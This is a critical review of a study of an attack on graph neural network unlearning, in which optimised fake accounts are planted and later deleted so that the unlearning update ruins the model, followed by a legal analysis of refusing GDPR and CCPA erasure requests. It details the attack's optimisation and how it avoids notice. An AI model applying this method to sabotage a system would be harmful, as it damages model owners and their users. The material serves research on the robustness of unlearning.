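where $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes and $\gamma > 0$ sets the weight of forgetting. Apart from scale, this is the earlier objective with weights $1-\beta$ and $\beta$ if one sets $\gamma = \beta/(1-\beta)$, so $\gamma = 1$ means that forgetting and retention count equally. The attacker then assumes that the owner takes a single step of size $\eta$ down this objective:

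$$\theta_{\text{un}}^{S} \approx \theta_{\text{inj}} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, g_\gamma(\theta_{\text{inj}}; S)$$

A single step takes little compute, and standard software can differentiate its formula. The attacker can therefore calculate how a small change to a planted node's features would alter the weights after unlearning, and through them the loss. Because the formula already contains a gradient, this calculation requires differentiating through that gradient.

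Huang and colleagues had used this technique on images, but the attacker in their main setting knows which unlearning algorithm the owner runs and imitates it. Zhang and colleagues use gradient ascent as a substitute for whatever algorithm the owner runs. If the owner's algorithm moves the weights in a very different direction, planted nodes designed for gradient ascent may have no effect.

The attacker trains a surrogate model $\bar f$ on $\tilde G$, treats its predictions $\bar y_v$ as the missing labels, and uses it in place of the owner's model when calculating the attack. Zügner and Günnemann took this approach in 2019. They also considered raising the loss on the labelled nodes, which is simpler and needs no predicted labels. A model that does badly on its training nodes will very likely do badly on the rest too, but a model that has memorised its training nodes can have a low loss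 on them and still fail on the rest.

The surrogate's predicted labels can be wrong. If it predicts music for a user who prefers sport, the attacker will try to move the model away from music, which might correct the model's prediction. The attacker in effect maximises disagreement with the surrogate, which is close to maximising error only if the surrogate is mostly right.

With both substitutes in place, the attacker maximises

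$$\sum_{v \in V_U} \ell\big(\bar f_v(\tilde G;\theta_{\text{un}}^{\Delta V}),\,\bar y_v\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{v \in V_U} \ell\big(\bar f_v(\tilde G;\theta_{\text{un}}^{V_0}),\,\bar y_v\big)$$

The second sum replaces the fixed limit $\delta$ on ordinary deletions with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of loss after an ordinary deletion. The attacker will therefore accept some damage there if it leads to enough damage after their own request.

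### From adjustable links to real ones

The attacker can use gradients to adjust a planted node's features, because these are numbers that can change a little at a time. Gradients are harder to use for choosing the node's edges, because an edge, such as a friendship between two accounts, either exists or doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues give every possible link an unrestricted number $\bar a$ and convert it to a strength between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

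$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar a}}$$

The strength is 0.5 when $\bar a$ is 0, close to 1 when $\bar a$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when $\bar a$ is large and negative. The attacker adjusts $\bar a$ together with the features, and turns the strengths into real links only at the end, by setting the $B$ strongest links of each planted node to 1 and all the others to 0.

Suppose a fake account has strengths of 0.9 to Ana, 0.6 to Ben, 0.55 to Carla and 0.1 to Dev. If it can form only two links, it connects to Ana and Ben.

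Zhang and colleagues don't round after every adjustment. Doing so would ensure that the graph was always a possible one, but small gains would never add up. If an adjustment raises an edge's value from 0 to 0.2, rounding returns it to 0, and the next adjustment has to start again from there. Zügner and Günnemann avoid this problem by making one whole change at a time. They use the gradient to score every possible change, make the one with the highest score, and then recompute all the scores. Their graph always consists of whole edges, but each change requires a new calculation.

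Zhang and colleagues prove that keeping the $B$ strongest links gives the allowed set of links closest to the adjustable ones. The proof assumes that every planted node uses its full allowance of links. Without that assumption, the closest set would leave out any link with a strength below 0.5, because that strength is closer to 0 than to 1. With a limit of four, the rule would link the fake account to Dev, even though the optimisation had lowered that link's strength to 0.1.

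Being close also doesn't guarantee harm, because the attacker optimises the damage on one graph and then plants a much sparser one. The sigmoid never reaches exactly 0, so until the final rounding every planted account has at least a faint link to every account it could befriend.

The number of possible links grows quickly with the size of the graph. If planted nodes equal 5% of Pubmed's 19,717 papers, there are about 19 million possible links between planted and real nodes. For larger graphs, Zhang and colleagues consider only links to nodes near those whose predictions the attacker wants to spoil, and exclude links among the planted nodes. Distant nodes have little influence on each other in a two-layer GNN, so these restrictions should weaken the attack only slightly.

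### Why a few planted nodes can move the weights so far

Under the one-step formula, planted nodes have a larger part in the update than their small share of the graph would suggest. The following result comes from combining Zhang and colleagues' equations; they do not state it themselves.

Let $R(\theta)$ be the loss on the labelled nodes that stay and $F(\theta)$ the loss on the planted nodes, both on the graph $\tilde G$. The owner trained the model to minimise $R + F$. At a minimum the slope is zero, the same condition from which Wu and colleagues derive their influence estimate, so

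$$\nabla R(\theta_{\text{inj}}) = -\nabla F(\theta_{\text{inj}})$$

The planted nodes pull the weights one way and all the retained nodes together pull exactly as hard the other way. Unlearning the planted nodes means taking a step down $R - \gamma F$, which gives

$$\theta_{\text{un}} \approx \theta_{\text{inj}} - \eta\big(\nabla R - \gamma \nabla F\big) = \theta_{\text{inj}} + \eta\,(1+\gamma)\,\nabla F(\theta_{\text{inj}})$$

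Once the owner has trained the model, the planted nodes' gradient alone determines the first unlearning step. The step's length is that gradient's length times $\eta(1+\gamma)$, where the $\gamma$ comes from the forgetting term and the 1 from the retention term. The retention term is meant to protect the model, but on this step it pushes in the same direction as the forgetting term because nothing balances the retained nodes' gradient any longer.

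Planted nodes can pull strongly on a model without noticeably affecting its accuracy. Suppose 20 real accounts and one fake account have identical features and neighbourhoods. The real users like sport, and the fake one claims to like music. Training settles on a probability of 20/21 for sport, about 0.95. The model classifies every real user correctly, and each contributes a gradient of size 0.048 with respect to the model's score. The fake account contributes a gradient of size 0.95 in the opposite direction, as much as the other 20 combined. More generally, if the gradients of 100 planted nodes balance those of 2,000 retained ones, the average planted gradient is 20 times as long as the average retained gradient.

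The attacker therefore needs planted nodes that the trained model fits poorly. If it fitted them perfectly, $\nabla F$ would be close to zero and the step would barely change the model. Message passing probably helps the attacker, since a planted node's vector is partly an average of its neighbours' features. For example, an account that claims to like music but has only sports fans as friends is hard for a GNN to tell apart from a sports fan. The definition also doesn't limit the size of the planted features, and larger features can produce larger gradients.

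A long step is not automatically a harmful one, though. Write $s = \eta(1+\gamma)$. For a very short step, the loss on the retained nodes changes by

$$\nabla R \cdot s\,\nabla F = -s\,\lVert \nabla F \rVert^2$$

which is negative. This makes sense: the planted nodes were holding the weights away from where the retained nodes would have them, and unlearning lets the weights move back. In the example with 21 accounts, the step makes the model more confident that the real users like sport, which is correct.

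The step does damage when it goes too far. If $\kappa$ is the curvature of $R$ in the direction of the step, adding the next term of the approximation gives a change of

$$s\,\lVert \nabla F \rVert^2 \left(\frac{s\kappa}{2} - 1\right)$$

The retained loss rises once $s\kappa$ exceeds 2, and the increase is proportional to the square of the planted gradient's length. The owner sets the step size $s$, but the attacker can influence the gradient's length and the curvature $\kappa$ by planting a long gradient that points in a direction where the retained loss curves sharply.

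In the one-parameter example from before, the same planted data and the same method give either nearly perfect unlearning or a ruined model, depending on the length of the step. The retained loss is $\log\cosh(t)$, the planted term is $-0.964\,t$, and training stops at $t = 2$. With $s = 2$, one step takes $t$ to 0.07, almost exactly the value retraining would give. With $s = 10$, it takes $t$ to −7.64, and the retained loss rises from 1.3 to 6.9.

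Damage can also come from unlabelled nodes that respond differently from the labelled ones. Let $U(\theta)$ be the loss on the unlabelled nodes. A short step changes it by $s\,\nabla U \cdot \nabla F$, so the attacker gains if the two gradients point in similar directions. If the unlabelled nodes were like the retained ones, $\nabla U$ would point against $\nabla F$ and their loss would fall too. The attacker can use links to change the direction of $\nabla U$. A fake account that befriends an unlabelled user becomes part of that user's average, and if the two share a label, weights that do badly on one tend to do badly on the other.

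By contrast, if ordinary nodes are deleted and the retention term still counts the planted nodes, the same derivation gives a step of $\eta(1+\gamma)\nabla F_0$, where $F_0$ is the loss on the deleted nodes. This step is usually short because the planted nodes' pull stays balanced and the model usually fits ordinary nodes well. The planted nodes can still lengthen the step by making the model fit their neighbours badly, which the $\lambda$ term discourages.

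The derivation describes only the first step, and only for a model trained to a minimum of its loss. If training stopped early, the remaining gradient adds one ordinary training step to the update. In the attacker's simulation the cancellation is approximate anyway, because the trained weights stay fixed while the planted nodes change.

Even so, the formula suggests why nodes designed against gradient ascent might also damage a model that uses GIF. Both methods start from the planted nodes' gradient, but GIF multiplies it by the inverse Hessian instead of by $\eta(1+\gamma)$. However, the inverse Hessian can change the gradient's direction considerably. GIF also overshoots where the curvature is small, while a fixed step overshoots where it is large.

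### Predictions on a graph that still contains the planted nodes

The attacker's objective combines the weights after unlearning with the graph $\tilde G$, which still contains every planted node and link. An owner who has honoured the request would make predictions on $G$, so the damage would instead be $\sum_{v \in V_U} \ell(f_v(G;\theta_{\text{un}}^{\Delta V}),\,y_v)$.

The earlier model predicts class A when the average of a user's feature and their friends' features is above a threshold. Suppose a user has a feature of 0.4, a real friend with 0.2 and a planted friend with −1.2, so the average is −0.2. The threshold after training is −0.3, so the model correctly predicts A. Unlearning then raises the threshold to 0. With the planted friend still in the graph, the prediction changes to B, which the attacker counts as a success. But when the owner removes the planted account, the average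 rises to 0.3 and the prediction returns to A. With other numbers, removing the account could make a correct prediction wrong.

Zhang and colleagues may have kept $\tilde G$ in the formula for convenience, or because they assume the owner updates the weights before deleting the accounts. Their measure of success, accuracy after the owner has processed the request, doesn't specify the graph either. The difference could affect many predictions. On Cora, planted nodes equal to 5% of the graph, with five links each, have 675 links in total, and there are only about 270 test nodes.

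The substitute for the unlearning method has the same limitation because it computes every loss on $\tilde G$. It has no terms like GIF's neighbour terms, so it leaves out part of how GIF handles the neighbours that the attacker chose for the planted nodes.

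## What the experiments show and what they leave open

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on four graphs with three unlearning methods. Accuracy fell by 13 to 60 points in every combination. Some unlearning methods also ruin a model when the planted nodes are random, so the attacker's careful design did not cause all of the drop. An attacker on a real network would lack several advantages that the experiments provide.

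### Graphs, planted nodes and comparisons

Three of the graphs are the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. The fourth, Flickr, links about 89,000 online images that share a property, such as location. Zhang and colleagues trained on 90% of the nodes and tested on the other 10%, as Wu and colleagues had done for GIF. This leaves only 271 test papers on Cora. The model was a two-layer GCN.

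The attacker planted nodes equal to 5% of those in the graph, with five links each. That is about 135 nodes on Cora, 166 on Citeseer, 986 on Pubmed and 4,460 on Flickr. After training, the owner unlearned all of the planted nodes with GIF, CEU or gradient ascent. CEU was designed for deleting edges, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they applied it to nodes. They repeated each experiment five times.

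They compared their attack with a control that had no planted nodes, and with five simpler ways of planting them:

- Random nodes have random features, labels and links.
- Copy duplicates labelled training nodes, including their labels.
- NewCopy does the same, but chooses nodes with many unlabelled neighbours and links the copies to unlabelled nodes first.
- TestCopy duplicates test nodes and gives the copies random labels.
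- TestLink also copies the features of test nodes and assigns random labels, but links each copy to randomly chosen test nodes.

They also tried three older node-injection attacks that were not designed with unlearning in mind. SBA and UGBA plant backdoors, and TDGIA is meant to lower a model's accuracy directly.

### Accuracy before and after the deletion

The table gives accuracy in percent for the optimised attack, with the standard deviation over the five runs. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell when the planted nodes were random and when no nodes were planted. A negative number means accuracy rose.

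| Method | Graph | Before | After | Drop | Drop, random nodes | Drop, no planted nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | Cora | 81.6 | 61.0 ± 6.0 | 20.6 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| GIF | Citeseer | 73.8 | 20.7 ± 0.3 | 53.1 | −1.6 | 1.6 |
| GIF | Pubmed | 83.5 | 24.4 ± 13.7 | 59.1 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| GIF | Flickr | 43.2 | 28.6 ± 13.8 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CEU | Cora | 79.0 | 58.0 ± 3.8 | 21.0 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
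| CEU | Citeseer | 72.7 | 22.8 ± 3.1 | 49.9 | −1.3 | 1.7 |
| CEU | Pubmed | 81.0 | 21.5 ± 2.3 | 59.6 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| CEU | Flickr | 43.2 | 28.6 ± 12.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | Cora | 82.6 | 47.9 ± 2.4 | 34.7 | 31.3 | 2.7 |
| Gradient ascent | Citeseer | 73.5 | 41.4 ± 9.9 | 32.1 | 25.6 | 6.1 |
| Gradient ascent | Pubmed | 82.8 | 68.0 ± 4.9 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| Gradient ascent | Flickr | 43.2 | 30.1 ± 10.3 | 13.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

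On Citeseer, the accuracy after GIF is almost the same in every run. The largest class holds about a fifth of the papers, so the model may be giving every paper the same label. On Pubmed, the average accuracy is 24.4%, which is worse than guessing among its three classes.

The five Pubmed runs vary widely, but this does not put the result in doubt. None of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations from their average, so even the run with the smallest drop must have ended at or below 52%, more than 30 points below where it started.

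The results on Flickr are much weaker evidence. By the same calculation, some runs may have escaped damage altogether. The model also seems to have learned very little before deletion. Its accuracy at that point is 43.2%, with a spread of less than a tenth of a point, and it stays at almost exactly that figure after several of the simpler attacks. The largest class on Flickr holds a little over 40% of the images, so the model was probably giving nearly all of them that label. If so, in some runs the attack may have done little more than switch the model to a different label.

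One of the Flickr comparisons also suggests this. With the Copy nodes in place and gradient ascent as the unlearning method, accuracy was 21.3% before the deletion and 43.3% after it. The Copy nodes duplicate real nodes with their correct labels, so adding them should not halve a working model's accuracy.

### What random nodes do by themselves

With gradient ascent, random nodes lower accuracy by 90% as much as the optimised attack on Cora, 80% as much on Citeseer and 84% as much on Pubmed. With only five runs, chance could explain the difference in final accuracy between random and optimised nodes on Citeseer and Pubmed, and the result on Cora is borderline. An attacker who knows that the owner uses gradient ascent could therefore skip the optimisation with little loss of effect.

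The optimisation helps least against gradient ascent, which is odd because the attacker's simulation uses that method. It helps most against GIF, where random nodes have almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues take the damage across all three methods as support for their one-step approximation, but the gradient ascent results support it only weakly.

CEU behaves like GIF on Cora and Citeseer, but on Pubmed random nodes lower its score by 41 points. Two simpler attacks, TestCopy and TestLink, lower it by 43 and 42 points. All three attacks give the planted nodes random labels. Copy and NewCopy, which keep the correct labels, lower it by only 6 and 2 points. This pattern fits the earlier derivation, in which the planted nodes that a model fits worst have the most influence on its weights. However, random labels do no harm with CEU on Cora. CEU's update appears to be unstable on Pubmed in particular,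 and almost any badly fitting nodes can trigger the instability.

The older attacks sometimes do considerable damage too. UGBA lowers performance by 12 points on Cora with GIF and by 29 on Citeseer with gradient ascent, and TDGIA lowers it by 24 on Pubmed with GIF. In most other cases they do little damage.

The strongest evidence that the attack works as its designers intended comes from GIF. On the citation networks, GIF lost at most five points with random nodes or copies of real ones, but between 21 and 59 with the optimised nodes. Ordinary deletions do not explain the difference. When Jain and colleagues deleted 10% of the nodes, twice the attacker's share, GIF stayed at 88% on Cora and 76% on Citeseer.

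GIF can repair a model after cruder poisoning. Planting the TestLink nodes lowered accuracy on Cora to 78.0%, and unlearning them with GIF raised it to 83.3%. Wu and colleagues found a similar recovery when they added misleading edges to Cora and then unlearned them. Removing the influence of these nodes and edges helps because they do their harm while they are in the graph, whereas the optimised nodes do harm through the correction GIF makes to the model when it unlearns them.

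### How much the attacker knew about the method

Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows only that the owner uses a GNN and some unlearning method, but the experiments give the attacker more knowledge in two ways.

The attacker's surrogate model is a two-layer GCN, the same architecture as the owner's. The tests on other architectures, described below, partly address this.

The other detail is harder to reconcile with the description, in which the attacker does not know the owner's unlearning method. The optimisation starts from an initial set of planted nodes. Zhang and colleagues used Copy nodes against GIF and CEU but Random nodes against gradient ascent, choosing between the two by "validation performance". The surrogate always unlearns by gradient ascent, so a choice based on the surrogate alone should have been the same for all three methods. The different choices suggest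 that the selection used results from the owner's actual method.

The experiments are therefore closer to testing a separate attack for each method than one attack that works on all of them. The choice of starting nodes could matter a great deal. With gradient ascent, Random nodes already cause most of the damage before optimisation, so an attack that starts from them begins close to its final result. With GIF, Copy nodes cause almost no damage at first, so nearly all of it came from the optimisation. There are no results for an attacker who starts from Copy nodes against an owner who uses gradient ascent, or from Random nodes against an owner who uses GIF.

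An attacker could avoid the problem by correctly guessing the unlearning method. Only a handful are in common use, and a company might describe its own in public. But an attack that depends on this assumes more than one that requires no knowledge of the method.

### Staying unnoticed

Before the deletion, the planted nodes move accuracy no more than a point from the clean model's on Citeseer, Pubmed and Flickr when the owner uses GIF. On Cora they lower it from 85.0% to 81.6%, a difference of about nine of the 271 test papers, while random nodes lower it by nearly two points. An owner who never trained a clean model would have nothing to compare with, but one who retrains every month might notice the drop.

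The model also has to stay accurate when other users leave. To test this, Zhang and colleagues kept the planted nodes in the graph and unlearned one randomly chosen ordinary node. They repeated the test on an attack without the penalty for damage from ordinary deletions. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the figures match those for GIF.

| Graph | Before any deletion | After one ordinary deletion | The same, without the penalty |
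|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6 | 80.5 | 75.8 |
| Citeseer | 73.8 | 72.9 | 65.2 |
| Pubmed | 83.5 | 83.0 | 78.8 |

The penalty works and weakens the attack only slightly. After the malicious deletion, accuracy on Cora is 61.0% with the penalty and 58.8% without it. On the other two graphs, the difference is less than a percentage point.

The last column shows how fragile the planted nodes make a model when the attacker takes no precautions. Removing a single honest node from Citeseer then lowers the model's score by nearly nine points.

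Even with the penalty, deleting one node lowers the score by about a point on Cora and Citeseer. If each further deletion lowered it by another point, ten of them would reveal the problem before the attacker had made any request. The losses may not add up, since some deletions could cancel out others. The test cannot settle this because it deletes only one node, and it does not cover Flickr, CEU or gradient ascent.

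### Missing controls and unknown settings

Zhang and colleagues report no retrained model, so the clean model has to serve as the baseline. Against that baseline, the owner's loss on Cora after GIF's update is 24 points rather than 20.6, because a correct update would also have recovered the three points lost through planting.

The clean model is not a full substitute for a retrained one, because the accuracy after deletion may have been measured on a graph that still contains the planted nodes. Testing a retrained model on the same graph would separate the effect of those nodes' features from the effect of the changed weights.

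Zhang and colleagues also do not report how many ordinary nodes they unlearn in the control without planted nodes. A fair comparison needs a request as large as the attacker's. The benchmark by Jain and colleagues makes such a comparison for GIF on Cora and Citeseer, but not for GIF on Pubmed or for CEU on any graph.

The settings are another uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues ran all three methods with their "official settings". GIF's most important setting is the coefficient $\lambda$, for which Wu and colleagues tried successive powers of ten instead of fixing one value for all uses. They tested GIF only on Cora, Citeseer and CS, a network of 18,333 researchers linked by joint papers, so no official value exists for Flickr or for Pubmed, where the attack on GIF did the most damage. A careful owner might have chosen a value that made both the correction and the damage smaller.

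The accuracies also differ between methods before deletion, when no unlearning has happened yet. With the TDGIA nodes in Cora, the model scores 75.4% in the GIF experiments and 53.1% in the CEU experiments. The clean model also scores three points lower with CEU. This is probably because the code for each method trains its own version of the GCN. Differences between the GIF and CEU results may therefore come partly from training rather than unlearning.

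### Smaller attacks and other architectures

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of planted nodes from 1% to 9% of the graph and the number of links per node from 1 to 20. Damage grew with both and then levelled off. At the default of 5% and five links per node, damage was already close to its maximum on every graph, so an attacker would gain little by planting more.

They also attacked two other architectures with nodes designed on a GCN. SGC, a linear version of the GCN, was about as vulnerable as the GCN itself. SGC's loss is convex, so this result agrees with the earlier one-parameter example, in which the correction overshot despite a convex loss.

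The GAT's accuracy fell the most. On Cora it dropped to nearly that of random guessing, about 14% with seven classes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the planted nodes exploit a weakness in message passing that all these models share.

A simpler possibility is that GIF's correction was unstable on the GAT whatever the owner deleted. Wu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trial, and a value that suits a GCN may not suit a GAT, so this could have happened if the transfer test used the GCN's setting. Unlearning ordinary nodes from the same GAT would test this, but the comparison gives accuracy only before and after the attack.

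### Fifty thousand fake accounts

Planting 5% of the nodes takes 135 fake papers on Cora. On a social network with a million users, it takes 50,000 fake accounts with 250,000 friendships between them and other users. The smallest share in the experiments, 1%, would still be 10,000 accounts. All the fake accounts have to pass the company's checks until it trains the model.

However, the planted accounts' share of all users may be the wrong figure to apply to a real network. In the experiments, about 90% of the real nodes have labels that the model trains on, whereas most users of a real network may never state their interests. If only 100,000 of the million users did, 50,000 planted accounts would supply a third of all the labels. The earlier derivation suggests that the planted nodes' strength depends on their number relative to the other labelled nodes, and about 5,500 accounts would match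 the ratio used on Cora. With five links each, those accounts could befriend fewer than 3% of all users. The experiments did not vary the share of labelled nodes, so it is unknown whether that would be enough.

An attacker can easily supply labels for planted nodes in some applications, but in others this is nearly impossible. Anyone can declare a taste for music on a fake profile, but in a payment system that looks for fraud, the labels may come from investigators, and the owner of a fake account cannot simply declare it honest. An unlabelled planted node can affect the update only through its neighbours, and Zhang and colleagues do not test this version of the attack.

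The attacker also needs a copy of the graph. Zhang and colleagues argue that crawlers and public interfaces expose large parts of many networks, and they mention social networks and decentralised finance, where transactions are often public. This is plausible for the links, but the features are harder to obtain. A company may use private data such as login times, and an outsider may not know how the company turns posts into numbers.

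Even a perfect copy of the graph goes out of date, because real users join, leave and make new friends while the attacker designs the accounts, creates them and waits for the company to train its model. In the experiments, the rest of the graph does not change between the attacker's calculation and the owner's training.

An attacker may not be able to produce the planted features either. Cora's features record whether each word is present in a paper, but the attack adjusts them as continuous numbers. Its final step turns the adjustable links into real ones but does not convert the features, so a planted paper could have a value of 0.03 for a word instead of 0 or 1. A real attacker would have to write posts that come close to the intended numbers, which might reduce the damage.

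The attack is also harder to compute on large graphs. With 50,000 planted accounts and a million users, there are 50 billion possible links to consider. To reduce the computation, the attack on Flickr considered links only to a tenth of the test nodes and a few of their neighbours, and made 10 rounds of adjustments instead of 200. Zhang and colleagues expect this approach to work on graphs with millions of nodes, but they tested it only on Flickr, where the model had probably learned little that an attack could destroy.

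In the experiments, the owner unlearns all the planted nodes together. An attacker who closes 50,000 accounts on the same day may attract attention, but one who spreads the closures over several months can't control which accounts the owner unlearns together. Unlearning the first group changes the model's weights, and the attacker designed the remaining accounts for the original weights.

A smaller or better-informed attack is still possible. An insider might know the features and the unlearning method, and an attack on a small online community's model might need only a few hundred fake accounts. The experiments make the attack credible under such conditions, but they do not show that an outsider could carry it out on a large commercial network.

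### Replication and later work

Zhang and colleagues promise to release their code once the paper is accepted. As of October 2026 there appears to be no published version, public code or independent replication. Anyone repeating the work from the description would have to guess several details, including $\lambda$ for two of the graphs and the number of planted nodes. That number is 5% of all nodes in the main text but 5% of the training graph in the appendix, which on Cora gives 135 and 122 nodes respectively.

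Other recent attacks on graph unlearning mostly target privacy, like those in *GraphToxin* (Song and Palanisamy, 2025) and *Lethe*. The attack in *Imprint of the Forgotten* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies which records a model has unlearned. Older membership attacks look for signs that a model has memorised its training data, but they work poorly on unlearned records, so this attack learns the patterns that unlearning leaves behind.

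*What Graph Unlearning Cannot Erase* (2026) studies networks of electric vehicle charging stations. It comes closer to the corruption attack in one remark, which warns that an attacker could misuse unlearning requests to make a model of the power grid forget what it has learned. Its experiments, however, concern information about past cyberattacks that remains after unlearning.

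## Whether a model owner may refuse or delay a deletion request

Zhang and colleagues consider their attack serious partly because the model owner cannot refuse the deletion requests it relies on. They write in their abstract that these requests "are legally mandated and cannot be denied". In their introduction, they more cautiously describe the requests as hard to reject, because the law often requires deletion and a refusal can have legal and reputational consequences. They cite three privacy laws: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and Canada's PIPEDA.

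Even if the owner must accept every deletion request, the attack works only if the owner also changes the model's weights in response, before there is time to retrain. An owner who can leave the weights alone or wait for the next retraining can delete every account on request without running the update that does the damage.

### The right to erasure and its limits

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can require an organisation to erase their personal data if at least one of six grounds applies:

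- The organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects to the use, and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue.
- The organisation used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child.

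Someone who closes a social network account will usually meet one of these conditions. The network no longer needs the profile to provide its service, and if it relies on its own business interests to justify training a model, the person can object.

The article also lets an organisation keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or research and archiving that erasure would seriously impair. None of these exceptions applies merely because deletion would make a commercial model less accurate.

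Some exceptions could still matter in an attack. EU rules against money laundering require banks to keep customer records for five years after the relationship ends, so an attacker cannot make a bank erase an account from all its records on demand. However, the bank may not be allowed to keep training models on those records. A social network that suspects fraud could similarly keep a copy of the fake accounts as evidence for a legal claim.

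A pending case shows how courts may weigh such interests. A former Catholic wanted the Diocese of Ghent to remove his entry from its baptismal register. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's news summary, describes an October 2026 opinion by an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice. In her view, he may seek erasure, but the national court must first assess whether the Church has compelling grounds to keep the entry. If the Church loses, it would have to obscure the details that identify him, but could keep the date and place of the baptism if they no longer identify him. The opinion does not bind the Court. If the Court follows it, erasure would require removing the link to a person but not every trace of the record.

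### Whether a fake account contains personal data

The GDPR protects information about an identified or identifiable living person. A fake profile of a 29-year-old music fan called Eva may not describe a real person, so it is unclear whether anyone has a right to have it erased.

The account as a whole probably contains the attacker's personal data, since it comes with an email address, a record of the IP addresses used to log in, and perhaps a phone number. The posts may count too. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers are the candidate's personal data, and a similar argument could apply to posts that an attacker wrote under an invented name. The case is weaker for Eva's age and taste in music, which are the kind of data the model learns from. If the attacker copied them from a real profile, they may be the personal data of that profile's owner.

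Under Article 12, an owner with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity can ask for more information. This is unlikely to stop the attack, because the attacker has the password to each account and most services accept a login as sufficient proof of identity. Demanding a passport with every deletion request would require the owner to collect more personal data.

### Refusing a request as abusive

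Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a model owner refuse a deletion request, or charge a fee for it, if the owner can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The same rule covers access requests, in which people ask to see the data an organisation holds about them. Privacy World's *European court rules on when first access requests may be excessive* (2026) points out that the GDPR does not define either term, which left companies unsure whether they could refuse a person's first request because of the motive behind it.

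In March 2026, the Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on whether a company may refuse a person's request for access to their data. Someone living in Austria had subscribed to the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler, and made such a request thirteen days later. According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a company may refuse the request as abusive if the person made it solely to claim compensation afterwards.

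The ruling concerns access, but it interprets a provision that also applies to erasure, so its reasoning probably carries over. Under the Court's general test, people abuse a right when granting their request would not serve the right's purpose and they have artificially created the conditions for using the right to gain an advantage. An attacker who opens accounts only to have them deleted fits most of this description. Sabotage may not be an advantage in the usual sense, although damaging a competitor's model could be one.

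Proving abusive intent is much harder. HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive*, a law firm's analysis of the ruling, explains that intent matters more than the number of requests. Relevant circumstances include the person's conduct and the time between providing the data and making the request. In the corruption attack, the company has to train a model between these two events, so the gap may be months instead of thirteen days. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU*, another law firm's note, says public reports that someone makes a habit of such claims can also be evidence. An attacker with 135 accounts in different names would leave no such record. *When access requests become abusive*, from the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, says the Court's threshold will probably be difficult to meet in practice even for access requests.

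### The proposed changes to Article 12

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making refusal easier in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the Commission's version, described in Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification*, a company could reject an access request if the person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The company would still have to show that the request was manifestly unfounded or excessive, but an explanatory passage would require proof only to a "reasonable level". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticised the change in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) because companies could refuse, delay or charge for access by claiming abuse.

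The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own version on 21 October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that, under that version, a request could be excessive if the company can demonstrate "an abusive intention". One example is a person submitting many identical or very similar requests with the sole intent of harming the company. This closely resembles the corruption attack, although Lewis Silkin illustrates the rule with access requests. The company would still have to show that one person was behind all the accounts.

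Neither version was law as of 24 November 2026, the date of Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's summary. The European Parliament had not adopted a position, which it must do before negotiations with the Council can begin.

Another part of the Council's text could matter more. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports a claim by the privacy organisation noyb that pseudonyms such as user IDs would often fall outside the GDPR. If noyb is right, a company that trains on a graph of numbered accounts might argue that the graph contains no personal data. The Council says that the definition of personal data stays the same and that the new text only clarifies when someone is identifiable.

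### Whether erasure extends to the trained model

The duty to erase applies to personal data, so an owner must change the weights only if they contain any. Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026), who present *ERASE*, a benchmark for unlearning in recommender systems, read privacy law as requiring timely deletion from both databases and the models trained on them. The European Data Protection Board, which includes the national authorities, takes a more conditional view.

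Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, directly or through queries. Authorities have to assess this case by case. The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model itself, so its owner can erase the stored records without changing the weights. If the model is not anonymous, a person may have a claim to erasure from the model too.

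This makes privacy attacks on GNNs legally relevant. If an outsider can reconstruct links or identify training records from a model's predictions, the owner will find it hard to argue that the model is anonymous. If such attacks do no better than guessing, the owner has some evidence that the weights can stay as they are, although a stronger attack might succeed.

Chen and colleagues argue that the law allows GraphEraser to leave its split of the graph unchanged after a deletion. An owner could also apply this argument to the model's weights, as long as nobody can recover personal data from them.

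A GNN typically needs users' features and links to make predictions, not only for training, so a company that runs one keeps them in a database. The owner has to remove a deleted account from that database whatever the status of the weights. The predictions for the account's neighbours then change because the graph has changed, but the corruption attack does most of its damage through the weights.

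### California's rules

The CCPA gives California residents the right to have a business delete personal information it collected from them. The business has 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45. It must verify the request, and it can refuse one that it can prove is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The CCPA also lets a business keep information it reasonably needs to help ensure security and integrity, an exception with no direct counterpart in Article 17. This might cover records of suspected fake accounts.

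California's law, the CCPA, is more explicit than the GDPR about trained models. Since January 2025, its definition of personal information has recognised that such information can exist in AI systems that can output it. The CCPA also treats inferences about a person's preferences as personal information, so a model that predicts each user's interests might count as such a system, although legislators probably had chatbots in mind.

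### Time to retrain

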